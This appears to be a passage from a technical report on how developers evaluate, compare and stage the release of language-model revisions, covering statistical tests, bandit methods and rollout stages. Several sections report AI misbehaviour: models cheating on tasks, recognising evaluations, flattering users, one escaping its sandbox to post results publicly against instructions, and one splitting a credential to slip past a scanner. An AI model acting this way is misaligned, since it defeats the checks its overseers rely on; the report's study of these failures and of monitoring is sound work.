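Suppose a developer's rule required extra safeguards for any candidate with a time horizon above 24 hours. The usual scoring gives an estimate below that limit, but the interval extends above it, so the decision depends on whether the developer must show that the candidate is below the limit or that it is above. Under the other scoring methods, the estimate is above the limit. Repeating the tasks could narrow the intervals, but it couldn't settle whether copying a hidden answer counts as solving the task. The developer has to decide that before the test, and it would help to report the cheating rate separately. Otherwise, a candidate that cheats more than Vt could look like a large improvement.

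The intervals are wide mainly because long tasks are scarce. METR's set has about 230 tasks from some 80 families of similar tasks, and none is longer than 30 hours. In METR's January 2026 update, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the rest. That update added 58 tasks and more than doubled the number of long ones, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. One of the method's main authors wrote in a METR note the same month that people often overstate how precise these measurements are.

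Changing an evaluation can shift scores by as much as the differences a developer wants to detect. METR reported in March 2026 that it had corrected a mistake in how it fitted success rates to task lengths. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. Suppose V0 had a horizon of 10 hours before the correction, and C scores 8.5 hours after it. C appears 15% worse, but if the correction lowers V0's horizon to 8 hours, C is slightly better. METR could recalculate old results from stored attempts, but if the tasks themselves change, the developer has to run V0 again.

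In one case in METR's analysis, better performance would have lowered the score. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattened the fitted curve and moved its 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR replaced all failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimated horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. A revision that only fixed those failures would therefore have looked like a serious regression. The choice of tasks mattered even more. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced the estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few optimisation tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

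### Errors that more data cannot reduce

Noise averages out as a test grows, but bias doesn't. The average squared error of a measured difference is

bias² + v/n

and only the second term shrinks with more questions. Suppose C is really 4 points worse than Vt, but the test favours it by 3 points, so that the expected result is a loss of 1. Under the strict rule with a 2-point margin, C passes 17% of the time with 500 questions, 72% of the time with 5,000, and almost always with 50,000. The larger test makes the wrong decision more certain.

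Bias is harmless in a comparison if it affects both versions equally. For example, a faulty answer key that lowers the scores of C and Vt by 3 points each does not change the difference between them. Biases that a revision can alter are a problem, and training often alters them because it rewards whatever raises the measured score.

Missing measures are a common source of bias. If no test covers emotional reliance, the tests will miss a revision that makes it worse, however many questions they include. Developers can look for gaps by building a version with a known fault, such as a habit of flattering users, and checking whether the tests catch it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method that used positive controls of this kind alongside its null test.

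User ratings are biased if people give higher marks to answers that flatter them. An A/B test with a million users would then measure precisely how much they like C, but not whether its advice is sound. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, described in a later section, suggests that this can happen. Experts can check for this bias by grading a random sample of the rated conversations for accuracy, and a few hundred such grades may be more informative than another million ratings.

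Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. If C behaves well when it detects an evaluation and worse with real users, adding more test questions of the same kind repeats the error. METR observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. It was somewhat reassured that the model's cheating and concealment were fairly easy to see. METR says it might worry more if a later model showed far less of this behaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. A lower rate of misconduct would then be ambiguous evidence for accepting a revision. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests cannot resolve this ambiguity, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

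## Dividing effort between the current version and new candidates

A developer planning a year of revisions has limited graded answers, expert time and user exposure to divide among candidate models. With thirty candidates, it would learn little about each one, but with only three, it might miss a model better than the one in use.

Testing is becoming the scarcer resource because AI systems now help build candidates. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) reports that an AI research agent can propose a solution far faster than it can evaluate one. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), an agent can test only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on heavy tasks if it waits for each result before continuing. Checking AI output also takes up scientists' time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who save time with AI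 spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The agents in these papers were doing research rather than revising a deployed chatbot, but a company that automates its training experiments can expect a similar backlog in evaluation.

### What a test is worth

A test has value only if its result could change the decision. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, turn this into a formula. Past candidates tell the developer how good a new one is likely to be. Let M be their average true gain over the current version, s the spread of those gains, and σ²/n the squared standard error of a test with n questions. The best estimate of a new candidate's gain is then

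θ × measured gain + (1 − θ) × M, where θ = s² / (s² + σ²/n)

The developer accepts the candidate if this estimate is above zero. When M is zero or negative, the average benefit of having run the test is

f(n) = s · [ √θ · φ(|m|/√θ) − |m| · Φ(−|m|/√θ) ], where m = M/s

and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the normal distribution.

Suppose past candidates averaged 1 point worse than Vt, with a spread of 2 points, and that 10% of verdicts differ between versions. The table shows four ways to allocate 2,000 questions.

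| Plan | Measured gain needed to accept | Expected total gain if all accepted changes add up | Expected gain if only one can be accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate, 2,000 questions | 0.1 points | 0.4 points | 0.4 points |
| 4 candidates, 500 each | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 20 candidates, 100 each | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 candidates, 20 each | 12.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Twenty small tests work best here, even if only one candidate can be chosen. But tests can also be too small. With 20 questions, a candidate needs a measured gain of 12.5 points to outweigh its predecessors' poor record, and few will achieve that.

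Making candidates more varied also helps, because the developer can discard the extra failures and keep the extra successes. If the spread doubles to 4 points, the value of a 100-question test rises from 0.1 to 0.5 points, even if the average candidate is 2 points worse than Vt instead of 1. This argument favours bold candidates only during testing, because one that fails with users does real damage.

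Tests cost money, so the developer should keep adding questions only while each one brings more expected benefit than it costs. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues give the example of a firm with 1,000 shops that wants to test an idea which would probably lower revenue by 5%, give or take 5%. If testing in every shop would cost 1% of revenue, the best test uses 110 shops and gains 0.16% on average. A conventional calculation, aiming for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5% gain, would require about 890 shops and lose 0.5%. If a full test would cost 5% of revenue, the firm should drop the idea without testing it. These results depend on the chosen numbers, and with others the conventional test could be too small. By the same reasoning, a developer should keep the current version if no remaining candidate justifies the cost of a test of any size.

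The formula also gives reason to doubt the usual 5% significance level. In the plan with four candidates, the best rule accepts any candidate whose one-sided p-value is below 0.36. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) similarly concluded in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* that if tests cost nothing, Netflix should test many more ideas on fewer users each and accept weaker evidence. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) found the 5% level far from optimal for Amazon's supply chain.

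These results concern average gain on one measure, where a lost point counts the same as a gained one. Sudijono and colleagues also allow for a decision-maker who weighs losses more heavily and therefore needs stronger evidence. A 100-question test has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it is too imprecise to be the final check on a safety measure with a 2-point margin. Small tests are better for choosing which candidates should get a full test.

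### Many small tests or a few large ones

The table is based on a normal distribution of gains, in which very large successes almost never occur. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that the best plan can depend on how common such successes are.

Suppose the chance of a gain larger than x is proportional to x^(−α) when x is large. A low α means a fat tail, in which a few ideas have enormous effects. If the typical idea is slightly harmful, a small test can only detect ideas whose effects are several standard errors above zero, and its value grows roughly as n^((α−1)/2), where n is the size of the test. Several small tests are therefore better than one large test of the same total size when α is below 3, and worse when α is above 3. For example, making a test four times as large doubles its value when α = 2 but multiplies it by 16 when α = 5.

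Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed 1,466 experiments on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in *A/B Testing*, a preliminary version of the same study. The experiments had an average of about 19 million users each. Their main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average measured change was 0.001%, with a standard deviation of 0.063%, but the best result was a gain of 1.5%. The researchers estimated α at 1.15, well below 3. A test with 1 million users would capture 75% of the value of one with 20 million. Testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users would raise the gains by about 18%.

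Two measures of long-term engagement had an α of about 4, which favours large tests. Bing's engineers considered these measures more important but rarely based decisions on them, because the measures hardly ever changed enough to detect. A chatbot developer could easily do the same, choosing revisions by thumbs-up ratings because a small test can measure those, and learning little about whether people are better off after months of use.

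The estimate of α depends heavily on a few extreme results, and a software fault in an experiment can look like a huge success. Azevedo and colleagues therefore removed experiments with any sign of technical problems, and they warn against applying the result to newer products or other fields. None of these studies estimates α for revisions of a language model. A company with a few hundred past candidates could estimate it from its own records. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical guide to using past experiments this way.

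### Screening in rounds

The plans above fix the size of every test in advance, whereas successive halving moves effort towards the better candidates as results come in. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) describes the procedure, which Karnin and colleagues proposed in 2013. The developer gives every candidate the same small test, drops the worse half, divides the same total amount of testing among those that remain, and repeats until one is left.

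Suppose a developer can afford 9,600 gradings for eight candidates that are each right about 80% of the time. An equal split gives each candidate 1,200 gradings and a standard error of 1.15 points. Halving spends 3,200 gradings in each of three rounds:

| Round | Candidates | New gradings each | Total gradings each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 400 | 400 | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 4 | 800 | 1,200 | 1.15 points |
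| 3 | 2 | 1,600 | 2,800 | 0.76 points |

The two finalists get more than twice as many gradings as under an equal split. However, a good candidate may be eliminated early. If one candidate is truly 3 points better than seven equal rivals, and the errors are independent, it has about a 9% chance of finishing in the bottom half of the first round. The winner also needs a fresh test before release.

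Successive halving doesn't specify how many candidates to start with. Starting with more raises the chance that a very good one is among them but leaves less testing for each. *On Hyperparameter Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020) calls this trade-off the main concern of the method, and *Hyperband* (2016) addresses it by running successive halving repeatedly. Successive halving is usually used to choose training settings, where the candidates are partly trained models and a longer test means more training.

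Early rounds can also use a cheaper test, such as automatic grading, and leave expert grading for the finalists. If experts charge $20 to grade an answer and each candidate needs 1,550 answers graded, testing 20 candidates costs $620,000. Screening them automatically and sending only four to the experts costs $124,000 plus the cost of the screening.

Screening candidates with less demanding tests is worthwhile only if the scores predict results on more demanding ones. Suppose the true quality of 20 candidates has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the screening scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true quality, the top scorer is on average 3 points better than a typical candidate. At a correlation of 0.2, it is less than 1 point better. Azevedo and colleagues report that about 20% of ideas in one area of Bing failed offline tests and never reached users. A preliminary analysis suggested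 that offline scores were weak predictors of online performance, so the rejected ideas may have been as good as the rest.

A bad screen can also favour the wrong kind of candidate. *AIRA_2* describes software bugs that inflated the validation scores an agent uses to guide its search. It also cites an experiment in which choosing final entries by true test score instead of validation score raised agents' medal rate on a machine-learning benchmark by 9 to 13 percentage points. When the score is unreliable, a better search just finds more ways to exploit its errors.

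The method in *AI Research Preference Models* screens candidates even earlier. A model ranks them before anyone runs them, and the agent tests only the most promising. This improved the final results with the same agent and search methods. Ranking is easier than forecasting scores because the model only has to put candidates in order. But if the model learned from earlier successes, it might undervalue an unusual candidate, so it makes sense to also test a few low-ranked ones chosen at random.

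More elaborate planning does not guarantee better results. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, and two of them performed almost equally well overall although their search strategies differed greatly in complexity. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents settled on unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers required them to explore for a minimum time. A developer who uses such agents to propose candidates should check that the candidates aren't all versions of the same idea.

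### A floor under total value

Screening limits how many candidates reach users, but some questions need real use to answer. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options and learns their value only by trying them. Ordinary bandit methods may try bad options often at the start. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, add a limit: at every moment, the total value earned so far must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the baseline would have earned. (This α is the tolerated loss and has nothing to do with the tail above.)

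Suppose the baseline earns 1 unit per period and the tolerated loss is 5%, so the floor is 0.95 per period. Each period on the baseline adds a surplus of 0.05, which the developer can accumulate and use to try new candidates. A candidate that might earn nothing could fall short of the floor by 0.95 in one period, so the developer must run the baseline for 19 periods to offset one period on the candidate.

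The paper's main method, Conservative UCB, goes through these steps in each period:

1. It calculates a range of plausible values for each option from the results so far.
2. It picks the option with the highest upper end, since that one might be the best.
3. It recalculates the budget on the pessimistic assumption that every candidate earns only the lower end of its range, in past periods as well as the next one.
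4. If the budget would stay at or above zero, it uses the chosen option. Otherwise it uses the baseline.

Exploration requires fewer baseline periods as evidence accumulates. If the results show that a candidate earns at least 0.90 units per period, the shortfall counted for each candidate period falls from 0.95 to 0.05, and one baseline period is enough to offset it. At 0.95 or more, there is no shortfall to offset. For a language model, offline tests could provide part of this evidence before any user sees the candidate. The developer could also give the candidate 5% of conversations from the start, which stays within the same limit even if the candidate is worthless.

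Wu and colleagues compare Conservative UCB with building up enough margin at the start to cover the worst case. Both approaches lose some value relative to using the best option throughout. Building the margin first multiplies that loss by a large factor, while Conservative UCB adds an amount roughly proportional to the number of candidates divided by the tolerated loss. Halving the tolerated loss from 10% to 5% therefore about doubles the added loss. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. In simulations with five options and a 10% tolerated loss, Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as a method without a floor. Another method, which had to meet the floor only at the end of the run, had a smaller average loss but fell below the floor early on.

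These simulations were the only tests, and a chatbot is more complicated than five options with fixed average values. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) comes somewhat closer because its baseline is a company's existing strategy, which may choose a different action in each situation. It assumes that value depends linearly on a known set of features, so a developer would have to find such features for conversations.

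The budget shares the weakness of comparing every candidate only with the original version. Suppose V0 earns 1 unit per period and a later version has earned 1.10 per period for 100 periods. If the developer tolerates a 5% loss relative to V0, the budget has grown to 15 units, enough for 15 periods in a row on a candidate that earns nothing. Users in those periods would not benefit from the earlier gains. The developer can avoid this by setting a second floor relative to Vt or by letting unused budget expire.

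### Harms that a total can hide

A minimum on total value lets gains in one conversation offset losses in another. That is reasonable for answers that are slightly too long, but not for advice that helps someone injure themselves. Suppose a good conversation counts as 1 unit and a severe harm as a loss of 1,000. After 1 million baseline conversations, a 5% tolerated loss would allow a loss of 50,000 units, or about 50 severe harms. Raising the penalty to 10,000 would still allow about five.

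*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) makes the limit stricter by applying it to the value actually earned rather than the expected value. It suggests this stricter limit for fields such as health care and investment, where larger losses than the baseline's are intolerable. The limit protects against bad luck, but it still combines all results into one total, so severe harms need a separate limit that good results elsewhere cannot relax.

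To show with 95% confidence that a model stays under a limit of 1 harmful case in 10,000 conversations, a developer needs about 30,000 conversations without a single case. Most of these should be simulated, because testing on real conversations would expose users to the risk of that harm.

### Trying only what looks safe

Safe Bayesian optimisation sets a requirement for every trial instead of a shared budget. Engineers use it to tune robots, where one bad setting can cause a crash. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) explains the best-known algorithm, SafeOpt. It starts from settings known to be safe, then estimates how well untried settings would perform and how uncertain each estimate is. It only tries settings that it predicts will stay above a safety threshold. From these, it picks out settings that might be the best and settings whose results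 might show that more of their neighbours are safe, then tries the one with the most uncertain estimate.

Suppose a developer can blend the weights of Vt with those of a new model, from 0% new to 100% new. The lowest acceptable score is 78, and the developer assumes that the score changes by at most 2 points for every 10% added to the new model's share. The score at 0% is at least 80, so blends up to 10% are safe. A test at 10% then shows a score of at least 81, which extends the safe range by another 15%, to 25%. A test at 25% shows at least 79, which extends it to 30%.

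Now suppose the true score falls to 77 at 40% and rises to 85 at 80%. SafeOpt will never reach the better blend, because it would have to cross settings it classifies as unsafe. *BOATS* (2024) describes this problem of separate safe regions. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several safety limits at once, proves that the safe region keeps growing as long as it can, but growth from the starting point cannot cross a gap between regions. In experiments with a rotating pendulum, the method in *GoSafe* (2021) found the best settings outside the starting region, while SafeOpt stayed inside it.

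Even without a gap, these methods have to divide their effort between widening the safe region and searching inside it. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) widens the region first and then searches it. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) combines the two, because a method that only widens the region wastes trials measuring its edge very precisely, and one that only looks for the best setting may stop widening the region too soon.

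Unlike someone tuning a drone, a language-model developer can run the 80% blend on stored prompts without harming anyone, so offline tests can cover blends beyond the gap. SafeOpt's caution is necessary only for effects that appear in real use.

SafeOpt's main assumption, that performance changes smoothly as settings change, is also doubtful for language models, because fine-tuning a very small number of weights can cause broad misalignment, as described earlier. The method seems better suited to adjusting a few settings, such as reasoning effort or the strength of a safety filter, than to retraining. The published tests described here used physical or simulated systems rather than deployed language models.

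### How often to revise

Developers have to pay for validation each time they release a revision, and waiting to release leaves users with an older model. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, choose the schedule that minimises the sum of these costs. Let a be the cost of one retraining divided by what it would cost if every answer in a period were wrong, and let L be the most that one period's newer data can change the error rate. Over T periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

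T − √(a/L)

Suppose a release costs $1 million, users get 10 million answers a month, each wrong answer costs $1, and one month of newer data changes the error rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. Then a = 0.1 and L = 0.005, so the developer should retrain no more than seven times in a year. If a release costs $10 million, the result is negative, so retraining is not worthwhile that year.

This is only an upper limit. If the error rate rises by 0.5 points for each month of the model's age, the cheapest interval between releases is about √(2a/L), or six months. Because of the square root, a release that costs four times as much should happen half as often. Cheaper validation therefore lets a developer revise more often, but cheaper training helps little if validation makes up most of the cost.

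Regol and colleagues also forecast the performance of current and future models, and retrain when the expected benefit justifies the cost. On seven classification datasets, two of them synthetic, this worked better than existing methods. Methods that retrain whenever the data change tend to do so far too often when retraining is expensive. According to *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026), retraining on a fixed schedule can require computing, validation and governance work and disrupt users before a revision is needed, or it can leave outdated predictions in use. That paper compares the deployed model with a second one that keeps learning in the background to estimate how much accuracy is lost by waiting.

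Another option is to revise less often as a product matures. *The Challenger* (2025) compares evenly spaced decisions with ones that become further apart over time. Over 64 months, monthly decisions require 64 rounds of evaluation, while decisions at months 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 require seven. The second schedule saves a lot of evaluation work if most of the improvement comes early. But a problem that appears in month 33 would have to wait until month 64, so a developer would still need a way to make urgent changes.

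None of these studies tested schedules for language models. In their methods, each new model is a replacement trained on newer data, but chatbot developers often also want to change the model's behaviour.

### Small revisions or large ones

Small revisions make faults easier to trace. If a release contains one change and the model gets worse, the developer knows where to look. If it contains ten changes and one is at fault, the developer can find it in about four tests by testing half of the remaining suspects each time. But if the fault appears only when two particular changes occur together, finding it can take much longer, because ten changes form 45 pairs. OpenAI suspected an interaction of this kind in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

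Search engines deal with interactions by testing many changes on overlapping groups of users. Bing (2013) reports running over 250 experiments on a typical day, with the average user in about 15 of them. Its software checked for interactions between experiments and automatically shut down any that badly hurt important measures. Azevedo and colleagues assume in their model that gains from different changes add up, and note that the industry has moved towards running experiments in parallel. A chatbot developer could do the same with system prompts and interface changes. It would be much harder with changes to training, because each combination is a separate model, and ten optional changes give 1,024 combinations.

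Larger revisions need less testing overall, but how much less depends on the version used for comparison. Suppose ten changes together may lose at most 2 points. If the developer releases them as one revision and 10% of verdicts differ from Vt, a test takes about 1,550 shared questions. If the developer releases them separately and compares each with the version before it, each may lose only 0.2 points. Even if only 1% of verdicts differ at each step, every test takes about 15,500 questions, or 155,000 in total. Comparing each small revision with V0 and allowing the full 2 points takes about 1,550 questions per test. The total is then 15,500, a tenth as many as when comparing with the previous version but still ten times as many as for one large revision. The developer also needs at least a rough check against Vt to catch sudden drops.

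Frequent small revisions bring users improvements sooner, but familiar prompts also stop working more often. A large revision concentrates the disruption, and people can prepare for it if the developer announces a date. The experiments on human–AI teams described earlier suggest that new kinds of mistake matter as well as the size of the change. A company that builds a product on a model has to retest it after each revision, so it may prefer two large revisions a year, while a casual chatbot user may hardly notice ten small ones. The developer can serve both by letting business customers stay on a fixed version for a set period, but it then has to maintain several versions at once.

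## Releasing a revision in stages

Offline tests cannot show how people will react to a candidate or what they will ask it to do. In a staged release, the developer gives the candidate to successively larger groups and decides at each stage whether to continue, hold or revert. Typically, staff use the candidate first. It then answers copied requests, with nobody seeing the answers, before going to volunteers, a small random share of users, larger shares, and then everyone.

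Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and candidate C gives a seriously harmful answer in 1 of every 100,000. For the table, suppose also that the developer notices every harmful answer and that each one reaches a different person.

| Stage | Conversations | People harmed, on average | Chance of at least one case | Highest rate still plausible if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
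| Staff, one week | 20,000 | 0.2 | 18% | 1 in 6,700 |
| Unseen, copied requests | 200,000 | 0 (2 harmful answers, not shown) | 86% | 1 in 67,000 |
| Volunteers, one week | 50,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1% of users, three days | 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% of users, three days | 3 million | 30 | almost 100% | 1 in 1 million |
| Everyone, one day | 10 million | 100 | almost 100% | 1 in 3.3 million |

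### How much a clean record proves

To calculate the last column, suppose each use has a chance p of causing harm. The chance that n uses cause none is then (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n uses without harm, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 uses without harm. If the number of uses is fixed in advance, supporting the same claim takes about 474,000 uses when one harm occurs and about 630,000 when two occur.

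Good candidates can also fail this test. A candidate that causes harm once in a million uses has a rate one-tenth of the limit, but it still has a 26% chance of causing harm at least once in 300,000 uses.

The bound also assumes that the developer recognises every harm. If users report only one case in ten and nobody finds the rest, the bound becomes 30/n. The developer then needs 3 million uses for a 95% chance of hearing about a harm that occurs once in 100,000, and by then about 30 people will have been harmed. A harm ten times rarer would take ten times as many uses to find, but would still harm about 30 people first.

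Staging therefore does little to reduce the number of people harmed before the first report. It helps mainly afterwards, while the developer investigates and reverts the revision. If that takes a day, the revision harms about 1 more person at the 1% stage, 10 at the 10% stage and 100 after full release.

Responding to a problem can take longer than detecting it. On 20 September 2026, a research model that OpenAI was training got around a block on internet access. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the run only about 2.5 hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI has since built a control that stops further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. In the example above, the fully released chatbot would handle about 1 million conversations in 2.5 hours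 and about 4,000 in 35 seconds, though the 35 seconds begin only after someone has decided to use the control.

### Staff use

Staff can find faults that appear in real work and describe what they were doing when something went wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff use revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

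In one internal evaluation, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the model followed the public benchmark's instructions to submit them on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to prevent outside access, and then posted the results publicly. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the full credential never appeared in what the scanner checked.

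OpenAI paused internal access and built new evaluations from these failures. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long runs, and trained this one to retain them better. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable when the outcome is not. The monitor can pause a session for the user to check. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

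The account is stronger evidence for limited staff use than for any wider release. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions the clean weeks covered, and a failure rate of 1 in 330 would still be plausible after 1,000 clean sessions. The replay also tested the safeguards on failures OpenAI already knew about.

Staff are a poor sample of the public, since few of them will ask the model for help in a crisis or spend days trying to defeat its refusals. Limiting a model to staff also doesn't keep its effects inside the company. For example, OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Staff can also connect a model to the company's code and infrastructure, which gives a misbehaving agent more to damage. In November 2026, an Anthropic spokesperson made the general point that keeping a model internal does not make it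 safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*.

If staff find a serious fault, the developer should repair C and repeat the stage. If they find none, C is ready for a broader range of requests, but the developer still knows little about rare harms.

### Running unseen beside the current version

In a shadow test, the system copies real requests to C while users see only the current version's answers. This can reveal crashes, slow responses, unexpected refusals and negative flips. No other stage tests C on the public's requests without showing the public its answers, so a developer can run this one for a long time. The main drawback is the extra computing power required, because two models process each copied request.

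A shadow test works best on the first turn of a conversation. After that, the user is replying to Vt, and C has to continue a conversation that might have gone differently if C had written the earlier replies. The test also can't show whether users would have followed C's advice. An agent in a shadow test can still send real emails or delete real files, so the developer has to replace its tools with simulated ones.

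OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on how the company forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, its coding product. OpenAI notes that a model may not repeat the same unwanted action in a replay, partly by chance and partly because the reconstructed environment is imperfect. This weakness applies to the replay of the long-running model's failures and to any other simulation of this sort.

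Real requests also help evaluate models that behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about how a task will be graded. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what OpenAI had expected. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the tests were more useful for ranking versions than for predicting how often each would misbehave.

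The developer can reject C at this stage without having harmed a user. If C passes, the remaining questions are about how people respond to it.

### Volunteers and approved customers

Volunteers try things that staff would not, and they can explain why an answer was bad, but they aren't typical users. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 1,000 conversations with users under 18, who account for 5% of the public's conversations but only 0.1% of the volunteers'. Over 50,000 conversations, a representative group would produce 2.5 cases on average, and the volunteers would produce 0.05. Volunteers are therefore useful for finding kinds of fault, but not for estimating how common those faults are among the public.

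Some developers choose the first users for their trustworthiness. In June 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the government's request, and called this a temporary step towards wider availability (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers. It planned to extend access to all approved customers of the same access programme over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

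Vetting users reduces misuse, but it also means the developer learns less about misuse from that stage. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less often. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, it refused 9.4% of questions, compared with 29.2% for Astra. OpenAI offers it only to organisations that can show a legitimate purpose and control who uses it. Years without misuse at approved laboratories would be little evidence of what would happen if OpenAI gave the model to everyone, so access should stay limited to approved organisations and not be treated as a step towards general release.

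After this stage, the developer can fix the faults testers found, keep C limited to approved users, or release it to a random sample of the public.

### A small share of traffic

Random assignment gives the developer its first fair comparison between C and Vt. It can show changes in ratings, complaints, refusals and how often people abandon a task. It can also detect increases in fairly common harms. Suppose Vt causes a certain harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and C doubles the rate. In 90,000 conversations on C, the developer would expect 18 cases instead of 9. A rule that stops the release at 15 cases would catch the doubling about 79% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. In the example service, the 1% stage would reach 90,000 conversations in less than a day.

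The developer should assign each user to one version rather than assigning each conversation separately. If the system picks a version at random for every conversation, a typical user gets C only once in every hundred conversations, so a fault that builds up over a week of use can't appear.

A 1% stage can miss a harm that occurs once in a million uses, or a fault that is common only within a small group. User ratings are also biased towards flattery, as described earlier. The developer compares the results with the margins fixed in advance and then continues, reverts, or holds the share at 1% while it collects more data.

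*Statement 35* of the Australian government's technical standard for AI requires agencies to phase in new systems and suggests splitting traffic between versions or starting with a subset of users.

### Wider shares and everyone

After n uses without harm, a stage with m further uses should cause no more than about 3m/n harms on average, at 95% confidence. Expanding from 1% to 10% of users for the same length of time could therefore cause up to about 30 harms, while doubling to 2% could cause up to about 6. But reaching everyone from 1% takes seven doublings, compared with two tenfold increases, and each stage delays the benefits of a good revision.

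Wider stages reveal faults that depend on scale. Servers may slow down under the load, and once a model is popular, people share ways to get around its refusals. These stages are also the first with much chance of catching very rare harms.

Changing C's share of conversations can also make C and Vt look different when they are equally good. Suppose users are satisfied with 80% of conversations on Friday and 90% on Saturday, whichever version they use. The service has 1 million conversations each day, and C handles 1% of them on Friday and 50% on Saturday. Over the two days combined, C scores 89.8% and Vt only 83.4%, because most of C's conversations took place on the better day. Comparing the versions within each day removes the false difference.

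Once everyone has C, the developer has nothing to compare it with. If complaints rise a month later, the developer can't easily tell whether C caused them or the users changed. The developer can keep 1% of users on Vt for a few weeks for comparison. Those users wait longer for the improvements, and the developer has to maintain two versions, but keeping Vt running also makes it easier to revert.

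### Checking the results repeatedly

Someone who checks a running test every day and acts on the first significant result will make more mistakes than the test's nominal error rate suggests. In 1969, Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that when there is no real difference, ten evenly spaced looks at a 5% test raise the chance of a false alarm to about 19%, and a hundred looks raise it to 37%. Ten independent tests would raise it to 40%, but ten looks raise it less because successive looks share most of their data.

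The same problem affects the 3/n rule. Suppose a developer plans to accept C after 300,000 clean uses, but sees exactly one harm, extends the test to 474,000 uses, and accepts C if no more occur. Either test alone, with its length fixed in advance, would accept a candidate at the limit of one harm in 100,000 uses about 5% of the time. Extending the test after seeing a harm raises that to about 7.6%.

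With alpha-spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, the developer decides in advance how much of the permitted error (alpha) may be used by each point in the test. If an alpha of 5% is divided equally among ten looks, the first look may use 0.5%, so the difference has to reach 2.81 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96. The developer can add or skip looks, as long as the results so far don't influence that choice.

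The budget can be divided unevenly among the looks. A plan that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979 saves most of it for the end. With ten looks, the required difference is 6.6 standard errors at the first, 2.95 at the fifth and 2.09 at the last. This makes it very hard to stop early, but the final test is almost as sensitive as if there had been no earlier looks.

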